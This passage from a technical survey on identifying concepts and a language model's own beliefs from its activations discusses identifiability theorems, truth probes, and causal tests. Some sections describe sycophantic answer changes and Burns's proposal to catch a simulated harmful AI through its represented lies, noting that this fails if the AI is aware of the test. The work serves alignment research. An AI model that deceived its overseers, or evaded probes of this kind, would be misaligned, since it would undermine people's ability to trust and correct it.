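The last row shows Rajendran and colleagues' method, which improved slightly on the simple average. The CCS direction barely beat a random one, but they applied it at a strength of 5 and the others at 15 or 20, so the results are not directly comparable.

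On a real model, a researcher can choose the filters and count the collections, but checking that a filter selects for one direction and has Gaussian errors is much harder. The theorem also assumes that the observed data are continuous, which fits activations better than words.

### What next-token prediction determines

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from text as a series of discrete words. They assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text $x$ and the next token $y$ (a word or word fragment). The concepts are discrete and may influence each other in any way. Let $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_\ell$ be all the possible combinations of their values. Under several conditions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has a final representation of approximately

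$$\mathbf{f}(x) \approx \mathbf{A}\begin{pmatrix}\log p(\mathbf{c}_1 \mid x)\\ \vdots \\ \log p(\mathbf{c}_\ell \mid x)\end{pmatrix} + \mathbf{b}$$

The representation is therefore a linear function of how probable each combination of concepts is, given the text. This would explain why linear probes work so often. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the difference between their representations lies along a direction for that concept.

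As in the result of Marconato and colleagues, the form of the model's output rules out nonlinear distortions of the final representation but not rotations. Identification up to a linear map still leaves much ambiguity. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, which the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ must compress into the few thousand numbers of a typical representation. Reversing this compression requires further assumptions. Liu and colleagues leave separating individual concepts to future work.

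Anyone with a model's weights can easily check one condition, that enough tokens have output vectors that differ in linearly independent ways. In addition, a text and its next token must reveal the hidden concepts almost completely, and the chosen tokens must differ very little in which concepts they suggest. A researcher would have to know the concepts to measure either of these last two conditions.

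Liu and colleagues therefore tested a consequence of the theorem. For each of 27 yes-or-no concepts, they computed a direction from texts that differed only in that concept and trained a linear classifier. In the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families, each classifier lined up well with its own concept's direction and poorly with the others. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. They trained the classifiers on the same texts they used to compute the directions, so the match is unsurprising, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

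### Concepts that explain differences in behaviour

Goyal and colleagues use a model's behaviour to decide which concepts to look for. In their main example, a language model is given a short biography and asked whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, its answer depends on the person's gender. Two concepts explain the four resulting classes of behaviour. The method uses the activations and the classes but no concept labels.

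It relies on two assumptions. The first is that the probability of each class $c$ depends on the concepts $\mathbf{z}$ through a linear score:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{z}) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{w}_c^{\top}\mathbf{z}\right)$$

Goyal and colleagues prove that a representation that predicts the classes in this way matches the true concepts up to a linear map and a shift. To remove the linear map, they also assume that for every concept, there is a pair of classes that differ in that concept alone. Changing that concept can turn some example of one class into an example of the other, and changing any other single concept cannot. Gender is such a concept for the two middle classes. When each coordinate matches one concept, moving between those classes changes only one coordinate, but after a rotation it would change two. The training loss is therefore based on finding examples from two classes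 that differ in only one coordinate. This leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers, so the assumptions held by design. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.05 without the one-coordinate constraint. They also tested sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Picking the two dictionary features that best predicted the classes gave 0.49 at the best layer. When they used the true concepts to pick the features, the best score was 0.76. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the autoencoders were not trained to predict these classes.

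In a case study on real behaviour, Goyal and colleagues divided prompts into three classes by how likely Llama was to refuse them. The method found two axes, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. They had no ground-truth concepts to compare these with, and they describe their assumption as unverifiable in this setting. A researcher could in principle test part of it by changing one recovered coordinate inside the model and seeing whether a refusal turns into an answer. They leave this kind of steering to future work. Even a successful test wouldn't rule out another single concept having the same effect.

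### A common framework and a check on trained models

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general recipe for such proofs. A researcher first states which distributions of concepts are allowed, $\mathcal{Q}$, and which ways of turning concepts into activations, $\mathcal{K}$. Let $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$ be the transformations of the concepts that keep their distribution within the allowed set, and $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$ the ones that the mixing can absorb while staying within its own set. Under some technical conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to a group $G$ of harmless changes if

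$$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q}) \cap \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq G$$

An alternative solution must satisfy the assumptions about both the mixing and the concepts. In linear ICA, for example, if we assume only that the mixing is linear, we can apply any invertible linear transformation to the concepts and get another valid solution. If we also assume that the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian with variance 1, we can only reorder them or flip their signs.

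The framework also covers an idealised sparse autoencoder. Suppose at most $s$ of $d$ concepts are active at once, every combination of up to $s$ concepts can occur, and the activations are $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the vector of concept values and each column of the matrix $\mathbf{G}$ is one concept's direction. The concepts are then identifiable up to order and scale if the spark of $\mathbf{G}$, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than $2s$.

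The simplest case is three concepts in a plane, with only one active at a time. The data then lie on three lines through the origin, one along each concept's direction. Most rotations of the concept values would make two or three concepts active at once, which violates the sparsity assumption.

Unlike most of the conditions above, this one concerns a matrix that the researcher has. Squires and Ravikumar suggest training a sparse autoencoder as usual and checking the spark afterwards. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large matrices, but there are easier lower bounds. A standard one uses $\mu$, the largest cosine (ignoring sign) between any two columns:

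$$\text{spark}(\mathbf{G}) \geq 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}$$

This bound is too weak for autoencoders of a realistic size. With 50 active concepts, it guarantees a spark above 100 only if $\mu$ is below about 0.010. But with 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, $\mu$ is always at least about 0.015. The matrix may still have a high enough spark, but we can't confirm it with this bound.

Passing the check would show that no other model satisfying the same assumptions produces the same activations, but it wouldn't show that the network's own concepts are sparse and combine linearly. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes. Real autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the true distribution may lie outside the set that the assumptions allow. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what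 identifiability guarantees in that case.

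## Assumptions that might make a model's knowledge identifiable

Researchers made the factors behind images identifiable by adding assumptions that the alternative solutions violate. Burns hoped to identify a model's knowledge in a similar way, by combining enough properties that only one feature has them all. He and others have suggested several such properties. Together, the properties need to rule out features like "Banana" and, more importantly, features that represent what people believe or what a well-informed simulated agent would say.

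### Labels on easy questions

A researcher can train a probe on questions with known answers and assume it will also find the model's view on other questions. The known answers rule out any feature that often disagrees with them, such as the presence of an irrelevant word or the opinions of a badly informed character.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend accuracy on easy questions as a starting point by comparing it with how we interpret someone who speaks an unknown language. We assume that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise we could never connect their words to the world. But the test questions need settled answers, which rules out asking whether people have free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins. On settled questions, the true statements are also the ones that the scientific community accepts and that are easy to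 check online.

Suppose a model represents both its own view and that of a simulated expert, and the two agree on all 500 questions that a researcher has labelled. Both features then have the same accuracy and the same loss. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the probe has found the model's own view rather than the expert's are

$$\frac{P(\text{own} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{expert})} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{own})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{expert})}$$

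The last fraction equals 1, so the labels don't change the odds, and neither would another 5,000 questions on which the two views agree. The sample does show that disagreements are rare on questions of this kind. If the views differed on 1% of them, a random sample of 500 would contain a disagreement more than 99% of the time. But the researcher wants to use the probe on harder questions, where the two views may differ much more often.

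The probe is likely to follow whichever view moves the activations more. Suppose both views match all the labels. The model's own view moves the activations by 1 unit along one direction, and the expert's moves them by 2 units along a perpendicular one, with "Yes" positive and "No" negative. With a penalty on large weights, training gives the two directions weights in the ratio 1 to 2. If the weights are 1 and 2, the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 when both views are "Yes". When the model's view is "Yes" and the expert's is "No", the score is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe gives the expert's answer.

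Only questions on which the views differ can correct this. Weights of 3 and 1 would give a score of 5 when both views are "Yes" and 1 when only the model's own view is "Yes". A few labelled disagreements could therefore lead training to a probe that follows the model's own view. Someone who already has both candidate probes can find disagreements without labels by comparing the probes' answers on a large set of questions, but labelling those questions is harder.

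Human labels record what humans know, not what the model knows. When the model is mistaken and the simulated expert is right, a correct label matches the expert's view instead of the model's. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods have an identification problem, supervised methods have a labelling problem, and it is unclear which is harder to solve. In his reply to Burns, Christiano thought that adding labels would make a method more likely to work, but that a method that needs them to perform well has probably overfitted.

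The experimental results are mixed. In the quirky models, where the alternative to the model's own knowledge was Bob's crude rule, probes trained on easy questions recovered three quarters of the gap on hard ones. The probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons still followed political leaning when the question was about factual correctness. In preliminary tests that added distracting features to mathematics problems, training on several easy datasets instead of one made little difference.

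### Salience and simplicity

PCA relies on truth being the strongest feature in the activation differences. This assumption rules out weak features, such as most accidental combinations of unrelated properties, but not a feature that happens to be stronger than truth in a particular dataset. Ordinary datasets contain such features, including how pleasant an answer is and which political side a statement favours.

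Truth can also be just one of several things that are easy to find. Mallen and colleagues tried random directions in their quirky models, using labels only to decide which side meant "true". Directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common. Some still tracked the correct answer when the character changed, while others tracked an answer that changed with the character.

Christiano relied on simplicity instead of strength. Simplicity excludes rival features that the probe would have to compute itself, but not those that the language model already represents along one direction.

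Further training may make a model's representation of truth less simple. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which a model answers a science question, then a user with relevant expertise gives a different answer. They tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth could detect when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but in the chat versions only 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Probes trained on this kind of falsehood still detected it almost perfectly, so the chat models did represent it, but along a direction less like those for other kinds of truth.

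### Stability across speakers and prompts

If a model has a view of its own, that view should not depend on which character is speaking. A researcher could ask the same question in many contexts and keep only the features whose answers stay the same. This resembles learning from pairs of images that share some factors, except that here the prompts share a question and differ in the speaker. The method excludes the opinions of characters who appear in only some of the prompts, but not public opinion or the opinion of an unnamed expert whom the model represents in every context.

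The quirky models and the experiments with historical role-play support this assumption, because probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer when the character changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a clear exception in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained a probe with labels on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They measured how well it separated the answers with

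$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[s(q_i, a_i^+) - s(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the wrong one. The margin was positive in an empty context. It became negative after a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave a few reversed answers. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both versions of each question, so that it had to favour the factual answer in either context.

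They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The same happened when Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation. The probe's readings swung back and forth during a scripted argument about consciousness between two chatbots. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

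Training on two contexts was therefore not enough to find a feature that stayed the same in other contexts. The consciousness questions have no agreed answers, but Lampinen and colleagues chose the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The margin on general questions stayed stable, so the direction probably had not lost its meaning altogether.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a character barely changed a truth probe's ratings. The two groups read the activations in different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the "Yes" or "No" in the chatbot's answer, where they may be closer to what the current speaker would endorse. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's message, but they got similar results when the statement was in the model's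 own message, so the difference in position may not explain the conflict. Their probe was also slightly sensitive to the character. For all 15 characters, prompting lowered the scores of false claims less when the character would have accepted them than when it would have rejected them.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs have to be stable over time, since a model can learn from its prompt. A stability test could therefore exclude the model's own view if that view changes in response to good evidence.

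### Burns's proposals for the remaining bits

Burns proposed two ways to choose from a short list of truth-like features without labels. The first uses questions that only a model more knowledgeable than humans can answer. A feature that represents human opinion should not clearly favor an answer to these questions, while one that represents the model's own view should.

A CCS probe's outputs are a poor measure of how strongly a feature favors one answer. Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by ten turns an output of 0.6 into 0.98 without changing any answers, and the confidence term in the loss rewards such changes. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Fry and others that improved CCS's accuracy even though the probes' outputs clustered around 0.5. A better measure would compare a feature's scores on the hard questions with the spread of its scores on easy ones.

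A feature can also be confident without representing knowledge. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, so a feature for political leaning could pass Burns's test on political questions that divide people. As a control, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest including statements that no model could reasonably be sure about, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. The model's own view should be undecided on these statements but decided on questions that only the model can answer. This control would exclude features that are confident about everything.

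A well-informed simulated expert would still pass this test. Researchers could try a small version of it with the statements that Sturgeon and colleagues wrote for their historical characters, which include modern facts the characters could not have known. A probe that tracks Darwin's opinions should give no clear answer on statements about DNA, while one that tracks the model's view should give a clear answer.

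Burns also proposes recognising a simulated AI with harmful goals by its lies, which should be easier to predict from the simulated AI's representations than from the model's own. The simulated AI says something false exactly where its feature differs from the feature for the model's own view. A researcher could therefore train two classifiers, one on the representations behind each feature, and compare how well they predict where the features differ.

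There is some evidence that models keep track of their own insincere answers, since probes trained with labels can detect when a chat model changes an answer to please the user. This doesn't show whether a model does the same for an agent it simulates. The proposal requires access to each agent's reasoning, but a probe provides only a direction for its answers. Burns also assumed that the simulated AI would not be aware of the test. The proposal would not catch an agent that is sincerely mistaken, because that agent has no lies to keep track of.

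### Whether the model uses the feature

People's beliefs affect what they do, so a model's own view should affect its output. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement "use". Their other requirements are accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and they argue that none is enough alone.

One of their examples shows how to test whether a model uses a direction as a representation of truth. Someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the direction towards "false", the model should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a direction that only affects how likely the model is to say "Yes" would also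 change that answer.

The test excludes information that is present in the activations but has no effect on later layers. Its result is sometimes easy to predict. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The result of changing a belief can be hard to predict because it also depends on the model's goals. For example, a deceiver and an honest speaker benefit equally from true beliefs but use them to say different things.

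Ying and colleagues tested the truth directions they had found in Llama 8B by adding each one to the model's activations. They then measured how the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one of the same type changed on 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it also reflects sycophancy. Still, the general direction, which best met the requirement of uniformity, failed the requirement of use, and the directions that met the requirement of use were not uniform. If this is typical, no single direction meets all of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, a possibility they accept.

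Information can also be available to a model without controlling its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. Probes read the model's position and whether it had the key. The researchers also estimated from its choices how much it valued each state. If $q$ is the probes' distribution over states, $g$ the estimated value and $T(s,a)$ the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, the gap between belief and action is

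$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

The gap is the value the model loses by not choosing the best action given the probes' readings. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right, the average gap was 0.51 when the model had to act at once and 0.29 after it had reasoned in writing. Some of this gap may come from errors in the estimated values, which predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four actions.

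The interventions are more direct evidence. When Okcu and colleagues inserted written reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the inserted text. Editing the activations during reasoning had a limited effect, even though probes could read the relevant information from them. In three failures, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked its path, but its action was to walk into the wall.

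Whether an intervention works can depend on the layer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes models that make recommendations based on a belief they update from evidence. The researchers averaged activations from 500 examples with a strong belief and inserted the result into another example. This changed the recommendation, while inserting a random vector barely affected it. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but inserting a different one no longer changed the recommendation. The model may have already computed its recommendation by then.

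An intervention can also succeed for a trivial reason. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that a belief about what is generating a text partly determines the next-word prediction. The directions that represent the belief therefore overlap with those that represent the prediction, and changing them may alter the output without involving the belief. To reduce this problem, the researchers changed the belief along a direction that leaves the prediction unchanged, and still found a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

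Simulated agents' beliefs can pass causal tests too. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences produced by interacting agents, and the networks developed a separate linear representation of each agent's belief. The paper replaced one agent's belief with one from another sequence, then compared the new predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The network's predictions depended on these beliefs, although they belonged to the agents it was modelling.

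To exclude such agents, a researcher would have to show that a feature affects the output whoever is speaking. The model's own belief about umbrellas should affect what it writes as anyone who wants to stay dry, unlike Alice's belief, which should affect what it writes as Alice. But Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a single direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a result from one context may not hold in another.

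### A difference in how models store their own views

A model might store its own views differently from those it attributes to others. If researchers could identify this difference, they could use it to distinguish the model's views from those of a simulated agent, even one that agrees with the model on every question the researchers can check.

Some experiments have found internal differences in how models process points of view. When reading short stories, models stored a character's belief and the reality along the same directions, but selected between them with separate mechanisms. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish false claims that a historical character would accept from false claims that the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), which suggests that the truth probe was not just detecting what the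 character would say. However, unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and the researchers needed labels to find both directions.

None of these experiments identifies the model's own view. "Reality" in the stories was what the narrator reported, and the separate representations in *Beliefs in feedback* all belonged to agents in the data. To recognise how a model stores its own beliefs, researchers would first need examples of beliefs they know are its own.

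A difference found in one model may also disappear after further training. Narrow training on bad medical advice made Llama behave badly in general and also rotated its truth direction, which then had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. After Open Character Training, the average cosine was 0.40.

The views of the assistant character that developers train a chatbot to play may be the hardest to distinguish from the model's own knowledge. The assistant is well informed, appears in most conversations and determines most of what the model writes, so its views could pass all the other tests. If the model has no view beyond the assistant's, finding the assistant's view is enough. If it does, researchers could identify that view only through a structural difference or a situation in which the model acts against the assistant's stated view.

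| Assumption | Rivals it excludes | Rivals it leaves | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on easy questions identify the right feature | Irrelevant patterns and badly informed characters | Human opinion and experts who agree with the labels | Works well against crude errors, but one such probe followed political leaning |
| Truth is the strongest or simplest feature | Faint features and rivals the probe must compute itself | Any strong feature the model already represents | Holds on some datasets and fails on others, including ordinary ones |
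| The model's view is stable across speakers and prompts | Characters who appear in only some contexts | Public opinion and agents represented in every context | Mostly holds under role-play, but fails in some long conversations |
| Human opinion is undecided where people are ignorant | Human opinion, where people know they don't know | Simulated experts and confident human errors | Little direct evidence, and current methods are overconfident |
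| A simulated liar represents when it lies | Deliberate liars | Sincerely mistaken agents | Models represent some of their own insincere answers, but evidence on simulated liars is lacking |
| The model's view drives its output | Information that later layers ignore | Simulated agents whose beliefs affect the text | Some interventions work, but their effects vary by layer and context |
| The model stores its own view differently | Potentially every simulated agent | None, if researchers can recognise the difference | Models separate some points of view, but nobody has shown which is their own |
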